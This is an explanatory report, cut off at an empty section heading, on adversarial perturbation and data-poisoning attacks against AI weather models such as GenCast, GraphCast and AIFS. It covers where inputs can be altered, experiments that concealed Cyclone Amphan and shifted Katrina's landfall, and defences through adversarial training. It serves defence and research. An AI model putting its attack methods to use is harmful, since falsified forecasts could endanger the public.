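# Protecting AI weather and climate models from manipulated data: robust training and anomaly detection

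## How an AI weather forecast is made and where its inputs can be altered

An AI weather model is a neural network that predicts the next state of the atmosphere from the current one. It learns to do this from decades of past weather data, whereas numerical weather prediction (NWP), the older method, solves the physical equations of the atmosphere on a supercomputer. Since 2025, several weather services have begun running AI models daily alongside their NWP models, because the AI models are faster, use far less energy and forecast better on many measures. Both kinds of model start from a description of the present atmosphere on a global grid. Small, deliberate changes to that description can make an AI model predict a storm that will not come or miss one that will. The steps between a measurement and a public warning determine who could make such a change and at what point.

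### From measurements to a gridded atmosphere

A forecast begins with observations, which are single measurements from weather stations, balloons, aircraft, ships, buoys and satellites. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental body that supplies global forecasts to its member states, receives around 800 million observations a day (Modigliani, Sandu and colleagues, 2026, *From space to forecast*). The centre makes about 60 million quality-controlled observations available to its forecasting system, most from around 90 satellite instruments.

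Weather forecasts rely heavily on satellites because ground stations don't cover enough of the globe. Local stations can support a forecast for the next few hours, but a forecast for several days ahead needs the state of the whole globe, and oceans, deserts and polar regions have few stations. A satellite in polar orbit scans the entire surface about every 12 hours, and a geostationary one images a large area almost continuously. According to *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting* (Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck, 2025), satellites supply nearly 90% of the data used to estimate the current state of the atmosphere. Their instruments record radiation at many wavelengths, from which the weather centre infers temperature and humidity. Stations, balloons and aircraft help to calibrate these instruments and reveal their biases.

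No weather centre owns more than part of this fleet. Imgrund and colleagues counted 49 contributing satellites under US agencies, 14 under the joint European organisations and 3 under Chinese agencies, and their list of operators also includes India, Germany, Japan, France and Taiwan. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) lists Russia as the nominal operator of one of six geostationary positions. At least eight governments are therefore involved, in addition to the joint European organisations. The group in which the operators coordinate their plans has 16 member organisations, according to COSPAR ISWAT's *The Coordination Group for Meteorological Satellites (CGMS)*.

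Data assimilation is the procedure that turns the scattered measurements into a grid. It merges them with the background, a short forecast that started from the previous estimate and serves as a first guess. A single temperature at a single grid point is enough to explain the principle. Suppose that the background gives 15.0 °C and a nearby station reports 17.5 °C. Suppose also that the background is typically wrong by 1 °C and the observation by 2 °C, partly because a station stands at one spot and a grid cell is many kilometres wide. The error variances, the squares of these figures, are then 1 and 4. The best estimate is the temperature *x* that makes the following sum as small as possible:

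J(x) = (x − 15.0)² / 1 + (x − 17.5)² / 4

The left-hand term grows as *x* moves away from the background, and the right-hand term grows as *x* moves away from the observation. The solution lies closer to whichever value has the smaller variance. It gives the observation a weight equal to the background variance divided by the sum of both variances, here 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2. The estimate is therefore 15.0 + 0.2 × 2.5 = 15.5 °C. Its error variance is 0.8, lower than that of either the background or the observation.

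If someone falsifies the station's report by adding 1 °C, the estimate rises by 0.2 °C. If 19 other stations of the same quality send unaltered reports from the same grid cell, the weight of the falsified report drops to about 0.04, and the same tampering raises the estimate by about 0.04 °C. Assimilation therefore reduces the effect of a single false value but does not remove it. The weights reflect the errors that a centre expects from instruments nobody has tampered with, so a false value that passes quality control gets the same weight as a true one. Part of the change also carries over into the next round, because the next background is a forecast from the altered estimate.

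Operational systems strike this balance for millions of values at once. ECMWF uses 4D-Var, which fits the estimate to observations spread across space and over a window of time. The resulting grid is called the analysis, and every forecast on the standard route starts from it.

### From the analysis to a warning

In the notation of Beucler, Neelin and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Pathways from Weather to Climate*, a typical AI model that gives a single forecast advances the atmosphere by one step as follows:

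x̂(t + Δt) = x(t) + f(x(t), x(t − Δt), …)

Here x(t) is the gridded atmosphere at time t, Δt is the step length, and f is the trained network, which computes the change over that step from the current state and often one or more earlier ones. The new state then becomes the input for the next step. A 15-day forecast takes 60 six-hour steps. An error in the analysis passes through all 60, and no new measurements correct the forecast.

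Four models recur in the literature on attacks and defences. GraphCast, from Google DeepMind, is a network that passes information between the points of a mesh around the globe and produces one forecast. GenCast, also from Google, starts each step from random noise and gradually removes it, so each run produces a different plausible forecast. FourCastNet, from Nvidia, represents the atmosphere partly as a sum of waves, and its third version produces large sets of forecasts quickly. ECMWF's model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), has one version that produces a single forecast and another that produces many.

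An ensemble is a set of forecasts for the same time, and its spread measures how uncertain the forecast is. The ensemble version of AIFS has 50 members plus a control. ECMWF starts all of them from the same analysis that starts the control run of its physics-based model. The members differ through random numbers inside the model, so an altered analysis reaches every one of them.

All these models are trained on earlier analyses. ECMWF trained the ensemble version of AIFS on the years 1979 to 2022 of ERA5, a reanalysis (a consistent record of past analyses), and then adjusted the weights using its operational analyses from 2018 to 2024. Clare, Hahner and colleagues reported in *Implementation of AIFS v2* that an ordinary upgrade of ECMWF's physics-based system, which changed the character of its analyses, raised the older AIFS model's errors in near-surface temperature by up to 20%. ECMWF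 had to fit the new version to the new analyses. The upgrade was not malicious, and it offers little evidence about deliberately chosen perturbations, but it shows how much a model's skill depends on input that resembles its training data.

By late 2026 AI models had become part of routine forecasting in Europe and North America. ECMWF put AIFS into operation on 25 February 2025, alongside its physics-based Integrated Forecasting System (ECMWF, 2025). Version 2 followed on 12 May 2026, when the centre also stopped its experimental runs of four outside models (GraphCast, FourCastNet, Pangu-Weather and Aurora). In the United States, NOAA, the federal weather and ocean agency, introduced three systems in December 2025: a single AI forecast, an AI ensemble, and a hybrid that pools the AI ensemble with the physics-based one. NCEP, the part of NOAA that runs them, built the AI ensemble on GraphCast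 and adjusted it to NOAA's own analyses.

Germany's national weather service, Deutscher Wetterdienst, has used its AI model AICON to complement the physics-based model ICON since 2 March 2026, according to its press release *Bundesverkehrsminister Patrick Schnieder startet KI-basierte Wettervorhersage des Deutschen Wetterdienstes* (2026). Environment and Climate Change Canada (2026) runs a physics-based model and gently guides its large-scale patterns towards those of GEML, an AI model built on GraphCast, while the physical equations determine how storms and heavy rain develop. GraphCast therefore remains part of American and Canadian operations. None of these systems includes GenCast, the model Imgrund and colleagues attacked, so results on GenCast apply to them only by analogy.

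A person still handles the last step before a warning is issued. Renate Hagedorn, vice-president of Deutscher Wetterdienst, said that human advice remains decisive in critical situations and that AI automates standard products without replacing meteorologists. A forecaster can compare the AI forecast with a physics-based one and with the latest measurements, but will catch a manipulated forecast this way only if the sources visibly disagree and there is time to investigate.

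The chain may soon become shorter. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes AI-DOP, a prototype that forecasts directly from observations, without an analysis. It steps through the latest 30 hours of measurements in six-hour windows and can deliver a forecast within minutes of the newest ones. The prototype shares the operational system's first processing of observations but does not weigh each observation against a background, so it lacks the dilution shown in the worked example above. Its developers list real-time quality control among the open challenges.

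### Where an attacker could alter the data

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to a model's input, chosen to alter the output in a way an attacker wants. Instruments make errors constantly too, but nobody chooses those errors to produce a particular outcome. Researchers assume a maximum size for the attacker's change, called the perturbation budget. Imgrund and colleagues, for example, capped the noise they added to each variable at 0.25% of the standard deviation of the background error, and required it to average zero over the grid. In data poisoning, an attacker instead alters the data a model trains on and leaves the data it forecasts from unchanged.

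Attacks also differ by what the attacker knows. *Explainability and Adversarial Vulnerability in AI-Based Weather Forecasting Systems* (Mahendran, Schmidt and Benn-Maksimovic, 2026), a white paper that the technology company Eviden wrote for ECMWF, distinguishes three levels of access. An attacker with white-box access has full knowledge of the model, including its design and weights. An attacker with grey-box access has partial knowledge, for instance of the training method, learned from published documentation. An attacker with black-box access can only submit inputs and read outputs.

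| Point on the chain | What would change | Who might be able to change it |
|---|---|---|
| Instrument | Observations at their source | The operator, an insider, an intruder in a satellite's systems |
| Transmission and ground stations | Observations on their way to the weather centre | An intruder in a network or command centre |
| Analysis | The grid from which the model starts | An insider or intruder at the weather centre |
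| Training archive | Past analyses and reanalyses (data poisoning) | Someone with write access to the archive or a copy of it |
| Model weights | The trained network itself | Someone able to replace the installed file |

A change made at the instrument, in transmission or in the analysis reaches a trained model as an adversarial perturbation, but the attacker's control over the model's input differs greatly between the three. An intruder who can write to the analysis controls that input exactly, whereas the operator of one satellite controls only some of the observations, and their effect on the analysis depends on everything else that enters the assimilation.

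In their attack study, Imgrund and colleagues changed the finished grid, not satellite data that then went through an assimilation system. They argued that control of one satellite would be enough for the attack. By their estimate, about 100 satellites feed ECMWF's system, so an average one accounts for more than 1% of the total observation error, and they set the limit on the size of their changes well below that. That limit is cautious, but the estimate does not show whether a satellite operator could produce the particular pattern the attack needs after assimilation has blended the altered data with millions of unaltered values.

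Mahendran and colleagues consider data poisoning the less practical attack because it affects only future versions of a model, and because the usual training data are well-documented historical records in which, they argue, alterations would be easy to detect. They make a partial exception for continuously retrained systems. This exception is somewhat relevant to AIFS, whose last upgrade used analyses from as recently as 2024. A falsified observation may affect the current forecast and, through the archive, a later version of the model.

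### Why harmful changes are cheaper to find for AI models

Every forecasting model is sensitive to its starting conditions because the atmosphere is. An attacker's main difficulty is finding a combination of small changes, out of millions of possible ones, that produces the desired error. At the one-degree resolution that Imgrund and colleagues used, a single atmospheric state has 65,160 grid points and more than five million values. Testing a change to each value separately would take more than five million model runs and still not show how the changes act together.

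A gradient replaces that search. For every input value, it gives how much a chosen forecast quantity, such as tomorrow's rainfall over a city, would change if that value changed slightly. Neural networks are built so that software can compute the gradient in one backward pass through the model, which takes about as much computation as a few forecasts. Training uses the same calculation to adjust the model's weights, with the past weather held fixed, until the error is small. Mahendran and colleagues describe an attack, in simple terms, as keeping the weights fixed and changing the input until the error is large.

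The calculation requires the model's weights, which are mostly public. ECMWF offers the weights of both versions of AIFS for download, and the developers of GraphCast and GenCast have released theirs. Imgrund and colleagues therefore treat white-box access as a realistic assumption for weather models, though it rarely is in other fields. An attacker can test manipulations in private and alter a real data source only once. Hardware is not a major obstacle either. ECMWF is piloting a package that runs AI forecasts on "desktop-like machines", according to its news article *Forecast-in-a-Box* (2026), and the experiments on GenCast ran on one server with four graphics processors.

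The same knowledge is far more expensive to obtain for NWP. Weather centres compute gradients of their physical models with companion programs called adjoints, which they have long used for data assimilation and for studying which inputs a forecast depends on. Beucler and colleagues describe these programs as expensive to build and maintain for complex models. Mahendran and colleagues call adversarial perturbations of traditional NWP unfeasible because of the cost and time involved. That is probably too strong, since adjoints exist and a state with its own weather service has the staff and computers to use them. For anyone else, finding a harmful change would be much more expensive with a physical model than with an AI model, but this does not prove that physical models would be unaffected by such a change.

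Some features of AI forecasting also make attacks harder. GenCast takes 40 noise-removing passes for each forecast step, too many to compute an exact gradient through the whole forecast, so Imgrund and colleagues used an approximation. Its randomness also makes it harder to find a perturbation that works reliably. The operational AIFS generates its ensemble members directly, without the repeated passes, so its gradients should take less computation. Attackers must also falsify observations before assimilation produces the analysis, so they have to choose their changes based on a guess at what the analysis will be. Experiments on archived weather leave out this obstacle.

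### How climate models differ

According to Beucler and colleagues, the purpose of a climate model is to estimate how changes in outside conditions, such as greenhouse gases, aerosols and land use, shift the statistics of the Earth system. It does not try to predict the weather on a particular day. One run covers years or decades of simulated time and receives no new analysis each day. A small change to the starting state would alter the sequence of simulated storms, but over a long run it should have little effect on the averages and frequencies that users want.

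The exposed inputs are therefore the training data and the files that prescribe the outside conditions. Attackers would not have to rush to alter them, but defenders also have months to check the files and repeat a run. A manipulated weather forecast can be checked against the real weather within days, whereas a climate projection may take decades to check, and some of the conditions that climate models explore will never occur. Mahendran and colleagues see a financial motive for manipulating climate projections, which influence insurance costs and property prices, and a political motive, which is to sway public opinion. For weather forecasts, they point to trading in energy and agricultural commodities.

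### Whether such an attack has occurred

Mahendran and colleagues wrote in a white paper dated 2 February 2026 that nobody had observed these attacks in operational systems and that they would require considerable expertise and sustained effort. This still appears to be true in December 2026. The closest known incident concerns the channels that deliver warnings to the public. During a heatwave in June 2026, pro-Iranian hackers said they had hit the US National Weather Service's website, according to Threat Beat's *With heat dome bearing down on U.S., pro-Iran hackers claim attack* (2026). They had already claimed responsibility for an outage of a platform that delivers emergency alerts in major American cities. Neither claim involved observations, analyses or a forecasting model.

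The lack of reported cases is weaker evidence that no attacks have happened than it would be for most cyberattacks. A perturbation the size of ordinary measurement noise would leave little trace except a wrong forecast, and forecasts are often wrong without any tampering. Unless a service tests its inputs for manipulation, it has no particular reason to suspect an attack when a forecast fails.

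## How far forecasts move when their inputs change

A forecast's sensitivity to a change in its input depends far more on the pattern of the change than on its size. Several AI weather models tolerate random errors much larger than those of real instruments. But much smaller changes with a deliberately chosen pattern can put a violent storm into the forecast two days later. A defence has to withstand these deliberate changes, but most robustness tests of weather models have used random errors.

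### Random noise

Lizerbram, Stevenson and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Test for AI Forecasting of Hurricane Florence*, added noise to the starting state of FourCastNetv2, the second version of Nvidia's model, in forecasts of the September 2018 hurricane. They drew a separate random number for each of the model's 73 variables at every grid point. The typical size of the noise ranged from 2% to 50% of the variable's own standard deviation. At each noise level, they ran 30 forecasts of 84 hours and compared the predicted path of the storm's centre with the real one. With up to 10% noise, the predicted path was about as accurate as with none. From 20% upwards it was less accurate, but it kept the right general direction even at 50%, when the noise heavily distorted the hurricane in the input. The forecasts made the storm too weak at every noise level, including zero, so that error comes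 from the model rather than the noise.

Noise whose average was not zero, by contrast, turned the forecasts into nonsense within a few six-hour steps, and the researchers left these runs out of their analysis. They suspect the cause is the model's first operation, which rescales each variable with a fixed mean and standard deviation. A shift of the whole field would then reach the network as values far outside its training data. The smallest shift they tried was 2% of a variable's mean. For sea-level pressure that is about 20 hPa, roughly the difference between an ordinary day and a strong storm, so they did not test how the model reacts to a slight bias.

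The researchers then replaced the entire starting state with random numbers. After 84 hours, FourCastNetv2 produced smooth pressure maps that resembled weather. Two variables still showed traces of the input. Surface pressure was mostly noise, and relative humidity formed coherent patterns but included negative values, which are physically impossible.

The Florence test covered only one storm and one model, but a broader benchmark found similar results for some models. In *Long-Rollout Stability in AI Weather Models*, Lehmann, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026) ran eight models for two simulated years each. In one experiment they added noise as large as each variable's full standard deviation, twice the highest level in the Florence test. Microsoft's Aurora and SFNO, the network design behind FourCastNetv2, removed the noise and then produced realistic, changing weather. Huawei's Pangu-Weather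 removed much of it but settled into unrealistic fields. The noise severely disturbed the forecasts of GraphCast and AIFS, and the first FourCastNet diverged rapidly. When the researchers replaced the atmospheric input with a picture of a cat, Aurora still produced plausible weather for the time of year within about 50 steps, or twelve and a half days.

A forecast can look plausible and still be wrong, however. When Lehmann and colleagues compared forecasts from noisy inputs with forecasts from the unaltered state, the error fell at first as the models smoothed the noise away, then rose as the two forecasts drifted into different weather. Five runs from pure noise gave five different weather sequences, and the researchers found no sign that Aurora or SFNO was replaying its training data. In another test, they gave Aurora and AIFS the atmosphere of 1 January with the date of 1 June, and within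 days both models were forecasting June conditions. The models' learned patterns of typical weather can therefore override the input.

A forecaster can therefore learn little about the input data from a realistic map. With GraphCast and AIFS, which several operational systems rely on, gross random corruption would at least show up on the map, but an attacker has no reason to corrupt the data that way.

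### Chosen perturbations

Imgrund and colleagues drew 100 sites at random from the world's 1,000 most populous urban centres, and a random time in 2022 for each. They then altered GenCast's input to try to make it predict extreme wind, heat or rain there two days later. They counted a forecast as extreme if it departed from the seasonal norm by more than the 99th percentile of yearly maximum departures, averaged over the globe. The results below are for the median of five ensemble members.

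| Forecast quantity | Average increase in input noise needed for an extreme | Average change in the forecast at the largest budget (0.25%) |
|---|---|---|
| Wind speed, 12-hour average | about 0.08% | +30.7 m/s |
| Temperature | about 0.08% | +24.6 °C |
| Rain in 12 hours | under 0.05% | +221 mm |

A 12-hour average of 30.7 m/s is close to the peak winds of a weak hurricane. Sites far from the equator needed somewhat more noise, though still less than the maximum allowed. Two older attack methods, designed for image generators and robot controllers, did much worse, and neither reached the extreme threshold for wind or rain within that limit. The measured sensitivity therefore depends on the strength of the attack. A better method could make GenCast look even more sensitive, and a defence that stops this attack may not stop others.

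The same researchers also hid three real disasters from forecasts by altering the input two and a half days before each peak. For Cyclone Amphan, which struck South Asia in 2020, the heavy rain disappeared from the target region. The intermediate forecast maps showed the storm raining out over the ocean and weakening before landfall, which a forecaster could easily accept. For Hurricane Katrina (2005), the predicted landfall moved away from New Orleans. The European heatwave of 2006 disappeared even outside the targeted area, but the attack cooled the forecast too much, leaving temperatures of 5 to 10 °C around the North Sea that would look suspicious in summer.

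Three selected events show that concealment is possible but don't give a success rate. Ueyama, Kawamoto and Kera (2026) came closer to measuring one in *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions*, which studies whether small interventions could one day weaken real storms. As a comparison, they applied the method of Imgrund and colleagues to all 219 events of 2022 that exceeded their threshold for extreme rain, changing only temperature and wind, 12 hours before the rain. Forecast rain in the target areas fell by 95% on average, and every grid point above the threshold dropped below it.

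These experiments changed an input only once. A weather centre replaces its forecast every few hours, so a real attacker would have to keep altering data until people had acted on the false forecast. Imgrund and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty but say the repeated updates could also help the attacker, because each background forecast carries earlier changes forward. Smaller alterations spread over a longer period might therefore achieve the same result.

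#### How large the changes were

In the GenCast study, the attacker added very small noise to every variable across the whole grid. The slides by Imgrund and colleagues describe the altered input as the true state plus natural noise plus an attacker's noise of much smaller variance. The study's percentages describe the size of the attacker's noise. The wording in the abstract of the version published at the CCS security conference, "less than 0.1 % of the measurements", is misleading because it sounds as if the attacker altered only one value in a thousand. A defence that searches for a handful of strange values would target an attack that this study did not test.

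The limit of 0.25% of the background error's standard deviation is ambiguous too, because the study also calls the percentage an "increase in noise", and independent noises combine through their squares:

total noise = √(σ² + ε²)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the natural noise and ε that of the attacker's. If ε is 7% of σ, the total standard deviation grows by 0.25%, since √(1 + 0.07²) = 1.0025. Ueyama and colleagues, following the original code, give the limit as 0.07 in normalised units. This matches the 7% figure if the unit is the background error, though they do not say so explicitly. The 7% reading also fits the study's own detection test, which caught most of the cruder attacks and could hardly have detected noise of a fraction of a percent, so it is the more likely one. With a background error of 1 °C, the typical change at a grid point would then be about 0.07 °C rather than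 0.0025 °C. Nobody would notice either change in a single value, but how strong a defence has to be depends on which of the two is right, because they differ by a factor of 28.

#### Attacks on FourCastNet and GraphCast

In *Forecasting Fails*, Arif, Chen and colleagues (2025) attacked the first version of FourCastNet, trying to make its 24-hour forecast resemble the state it predicted for five days ahead. When they altered only near-surface temperature, but over the whole globe, the forecast came close to that target. When they confined the change to South America, the forecast there shifted but did not take on the target temperatures. They suspect that the model dilutes a local change by mixing information from neighbouring regions as it steps forward.

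For comparison they used random noise of 0.3 standard deviations, which FourCastNet's developers had found to have little effect on its average forecast. The global perturbation was 0.565 times the size of that noise and the regional one 0.105 times. These ratios make the perturbations look smaller than they were. The random noise covered 20 variables at about a million grid points, whereas the global perturbation changed one variable and the regional one changed that variable at about 6% of the points. The size per altered value follows from the reported ratios:

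- global: 0.565 × 0.3 × √20 ≈ 0.76 standard deviations
- regional: 0.105 × 0.3 × √(20 / 0.058) ≈ 0.59 standard deviations

The attack changed the values it altered by two to two and a half times as much as the random noise did. These changes exceeded half a standard deviation, which for temperatures across the globe is many degrees, and a comparison with nearby stations would reveal them. The study shows that the pattern of a change affects FourCastNet's forecasts, but it is much weaker evidence than the GenCast experiments that such a change could go unnoticed.

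The evidence for GraphCast is a conference abstract without figures. *Exploring Adversarial Attacks in AI Weather Models* (Froelich and Engelke, 2026) reports that chosen perturbations effectively control the tropical cyclone tracks predicted by the operational version of the model. The resulting forecasts were blurrier than usual and had unrealistic gradients of temperature, wind and geopotential (a measure of the height of pressure surfaces).

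### Why chosen changes outweigh random ones

A very simple model accounts for most of the gap. Suppose that a forecast quantity, such as tomorrow's rain over a city, depends on *n* input values, all with the same weight *w*. If each input changes by a small amount δ, the forecast changes by

Δy = w (δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δₙ)

If every input changes by ε, up or down at random, most of the changes cancel. The sum of *n* random signs is typically about √n, so the forecast moves by about wε√n. If an attacker picks the signs so that nothing cancels, the forecast moves by wεn. The attacker's changes therefore move the forecast about √n times as far as random ones of the same size, which is 10 times for 100 inputs and about 2,200 times for the five million values of a GenCast input.

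Real weights differ, since the rain over a city depends more on the air upwind than on the air over the opposite hemisphere. The ratio is still √n as long as the budget limits only the overall standard deviation of the perturbation, because the attacker can then make larger changes where the weights are larger. Random noise moves the forecast by about ε√(Σw²), and the best chosen pattern moves it by ε√n √(Σw²). Separate limits for each variable, as in the GenCast study, reduce the ratio somewhat. Incomplete control reduces it further, but an attacker who can set only one value in a hundred still controls 50,000 of them, and a chosen pattern over those values moves the forecast more than 200 times as far as random noise over the same values.

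The gap widens on finer grids, and for FourCastNetv2, which takes about 76 million values, the ratio is about 8,700. In the linear model, the 10% noise that hardly affected Hurricane Florence's forecast track would have the same effect as a chosen perturbation of about 0.001% of a standard deviation. This figure is only an illustration, because neural networks are not linear and a forecast cannot keep changing in proportion to the perturbation indefinitely. Random noise also consists largely of grid-scale detail, which models such as Aurora and SFNO smooth away, while an attacker can choose broad patterns that survive the smoothing. The simplest pattern that does not cancel out is a uniform shift, the case in which FourCastNetv2 broke down.

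### How the atmosphere amplifies small differences

A large reaction to a small change is not in itself a defect, because the real atmosphere reacts that way too. In the simplest description, an error doubles in a fixed time *T*:

e(t) = e₀ × 2^(t/T)

If the analysis is wrong by 0.1 °C and the error doubles every two days, it reaches 0.2 °C after two days and 3.2 °C after ten. Halving the initial error to 0.05 °C delays each of these values by two days. If the doubling time stayed the same however small the error was, each further halving would add another two days, and sufficiently accurate measurements would make it possible to forecast the weather arbitrarily far ahead.

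The butterfly effect, in the strict sense meteorologists use, rules this out. The smaller an error is, the faster it grows. Rising air in showers and thunderstorms amplifies tiny differences within hours, and the disturbances then spread to larger scales until they affect whole weather systems. Each halving of the initial error therefore extends the forecast by less than the one before. If the first halving adds two days, the second one day, the third half a day and so on, the total gain stays below four days, however precise the instruments become.

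### Whether AI models reproduce this growth

AI models still react to altered inputs, but they mostly lack the extra-fast growth of very small errors seen in physics-based models. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, started both kinds of model from sets of states that differed by smaller and smaller amounts. In the physics-based models, the smallest differences grew by orders of magnitude within a day or two. In the AI models, they grew exponentially at a steady rate that did not depend on their size. The two kinds of model behaved alike when the initial differences were large.

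Hassanzadeh and colleagues argue that AI weather models lack the butterfly effect, in which small errors grow rapidly, because their training data omit small and fast processes. They tested this on a standard toy model of the atmosphere, a set of equations with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. A network trained only on the slow variables at long intervals forecast them well and showed no butterfly effect. A network of the same design trained on all the variables at every time step did show the effect, but its forecasts were about seven times less accurate.

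Pangu-Weather gave a similar result. Errors grew steadily in the version with 24-hour steps, and its forecasts were useful for 9.3 days. The version with one-hour steps had fast error growth resembling the butterfly effect, and its forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days. Low sensitivity to tiny errors therefore seems to be part of why AI models forecast so well. The researchers do not claim that the one-hour version reproduces the true butterfly effect, and at the smallest scales its spread exceeded what is physically possible.

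Newer models that produce ensembles show much the same gap. In *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026) compared four of them (GenCast, FourCastNet 3, the ensemble version of AIFS, and NeuralGCM) with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. Differences between ensemble members grew realistically over distances of 4,000 km and more, but the AI models reproduced the rapid initial growth at small scales poorly. The clearest case was NeuralGCM, a Google model that combines physical equations with a neural network. Its members started out much too similar at around 400 km, and the differences between them did not catch up. The comparison covers only one starting date. It also bears only indirectly on attacks, because the spread came from random numbers inside the models rather than from altered inputs. Beucler and colleagues likewise report that the butterfly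 effect is in some cases muted or absent in models trained on reanalyses.

A model can be too insensitive to tiny errors in the butterfly experiments and still be easy to manipulate. Those experiments follow small differences that aren't aimed at any particular forecast, and measure how far they spread on average over the globe. An attacker searches for the one pattern that most changes the forecast for one place, and a model can be too sensitive to that pattern even if its average response to small differences is too weak.

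### Robustness as the absence of excess sensitivity

A good weather model has to produce different forecasts for two nearly identical atmospheres when they would develop differently. In image recognition, the usual aim is for the answer to stay the same after a small change to the input, since a picture of a cat with slight noise still shows a cat. A weather model that always returned the average weather for the date, whatever its input, would meet that aim but would be useless for forecasting.

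A more sensible standard is that a model should be no more sensitive than the atmosphere. For a forecast quantity such as rain over a city, this means that for every perturbation δ within the budget,

|F(x + δ) − F(x)| ≤ |A(x + δ) − A(x)| + τ

F is the model's forecast from a given starting state, A is what the real atmosphere would do from that state, and τ is an allowance for ordinary forecast error. Excess sensitivity is the amount by which the left side exceeds the right. Suppose a perturbation reduces the rain in an AI forecast by 80 mm. If the real atmosphere, started from the altered state, would also have produced 80 mm less, the model responded correctly and the error is in the analysis. If the atmosphere would have produced only 5 mm less, the excess is 75 mm minus τ.

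Nobody can rerun the real atmosphere, so the comparison has to use a physics-based model. Ueyama and colleagues explain that such a model needs a starting state in which wind, pressure and temperature balance one another, and that a perturbation upsetting this balance may die away in the first hours. They leave the test for future work. Typical error-doubling times cannot replace this test, because some patterns in the atmosphere grow much faster than the average error, and an attacker would look for those.

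Indirect evidence suggests that much of the models' reaction to changed inputs is excessive. When Ueyama and colleagues applied the attack to rain in India and Mozambique, the rain almost vanished from the forecast without appearing in neighbouring areas, which is hard to explain physically. The largest changes to temperature and wind were high in the atmosphere, although heavy rain of this kind depends mainly on the lower and middle layers. Ueyama and colleagues also fed the perturbations made for GenCast into GraphCast. The forecast rain decreased in an Indian and a Brazilian case, but not enough in a Japanese one. A change that works on one model and fails on another probably exploits a quirk of the first. Success on both models is weaker evidence that the response is physically realistic, because both come from Google and learned from the same reanalysis, so they may share some faults.

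Some of the sensitivity reflects real physics. Beucler and colleagues cite studies in which the gradients of AI models recovered physically meaningful patterns for extreme events. Ueyama and colleagues also tried a gentler method that keeps the altered state closer to weather that is likely under GenCast. Depending on the strength of the method, it reduced forecast rain by 31% to 85% and moved some of the rain to nearby areas, as a real change in the weather might. It is unknown how much of that reduction a physics-based model would reproduce.

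The standard also limits what changes to the model can achieve. Training a model to remove excess sensitivity would make attacks harder, but lowering sensitivity below that of the atmosphere would reduce forecast skill. Even a model that met the standard exactly would turn a false analysis into a false forecast whenever the real atmosphere would have magnified the same difference, and only checks on the data can prevent that.

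## Adversarial training

Adversarial training aims to remove a model's excess sensitivity during training. Developers perturb the training inputs, within a set size limit, to make the model's error as large as possible, and the model must learn to forecast well despite the perturbations. Imgrund and colleagues note that the method has made models more robust in other fields. Researchers have tried it in forecasting wind power, electricity use, road traffic, river flow and births, with results ranging from a large gain to almost none. A literature search in early December 2026 found no published test on a global AI weather model, so conclusions about such models rest on theory and on results from these smaller forecasting models.

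### One training step

Ordinary training looks for the weights θ that make the average error small over an archive of pairs (x, y), where x is a past state of the atmosphere and y is the weather that followed. Heinrich, Scholz and colleagues (2023), in *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Wind Power Forecasts*, write the adversarial version as a minimum over a maximum:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ in S of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

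Here f_θ is the model with weights θ, L is a measure of error such as the squared error, and S is the set of all perturbations δ that the budget allows. The maximum stands for an attacker who knows the current weights, and the minimum is ordinary training on whatever that attacker produces. A single training step has three parts:

1. With the weights held fixed, the program searches for the perturbation within the budget that makes the error largest. It follows the gradient of the error with respect to the input and repeats this several times, cutting back any change that exceeds the budget.
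2. It runs the model from the perturbed state x + δ and computes the error against y.
3. It adjusts the weights to make that error smaller.

The program then discards the perturbation, because it exploited weights that no longer exist, and the next step begins with a new search.

The search finds a large error but cannot prove that no larger one exists. If the search is weak, the model learns to resist weak attacks and looks more robust than it is. This matters for weather models because the experiments on GenCast showed that a newly designed attack can succeed where older ones fail.

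### Why robustness costs accuracy

A linear model is simple enough to solve the inner maximum exactly. Suppose the forecast is w·x, a weighted sum of the inputs, and an attacker can change each input by up to ε. The error is then y − w·x − w·δ. By choosing the signs so that nothing cancels, the attacker can add at most ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|), or ε‖w‖₁ for short, so

worst squared error = (|y − w·x| + ε‖w‖₁)²

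Multiplied out, with e for the ordinary error y − w·x, this is

e² + 2ε|e|‖w‖₁ + ε²‖w‖₁²

Ordinary training minimises only e². The other two terms grow with the weights, so adversarial training leads to smaller weights and a worse fit to the data. If the budget limits only the perturbation's overall standard deviation, ε√n √(Σw²) replaces ε‖w‖₁, and large weights still increase the loss.

Suppose, for example, that the wind along a strait rises by 2 m/s for every 1 hPa of pressure difference between its ends, and that local effects missing from the model's inputs add or subtract 1 m/s. In the training data, the pressure difference is +1 or −1 hPa, equally often. The model forecasts the wind by multiplying the difference by a single weight w, so the two pressure readings have weights w and −w, and ‖w‖₁ = 2w. An attacker can change each reading by 0.25 hPa and so move the forecast by 0.5w.

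Ordinary training finds the true value, w = 2. The forecast is then always wrong by 1 m/s because of the local effects, and an attack raises this to 2 m/s. Adversarial training instead minimises the average worst squared error, which for weights between 1 and 3 is

(2 − w)² + 1 + w + w²/4

The minimum is at w = 1.2.

| Training | Weight | Mean squared error, untouched inputs | Mean squared error, attacked inputs |
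|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.0 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| Adversarial | 1.2 | 1.64 | 3.20 |

The error on attacked inputs falls by a fifth, but the error on untouched inputs rises by almost two thirds. The second model reacts too weakly to every pressure difference, whether it comes from an attack or from the weather. In a real forecast, the same fault would make storms too weak, a problem AI weather models already have to some extent, as the forecasts of Hurricane Florence showed.

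How much accuracy the model loses through adversarial training depends on how large the attack budget is relative to the natural signal. If the pressure differences in the training data were +3 and −3 hPa, the best weight under the same attack would be about 1.89, and the model would lose little accuracy. The budgets in the GenCast study were far smaller than day-to-day changes in the weather, which favours adversarial training. But ‖w‖₁ adds up the absolute weights of millions of inputs in a global model, so even a tiny ε can produce a large penalty.

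### How much computing it takes

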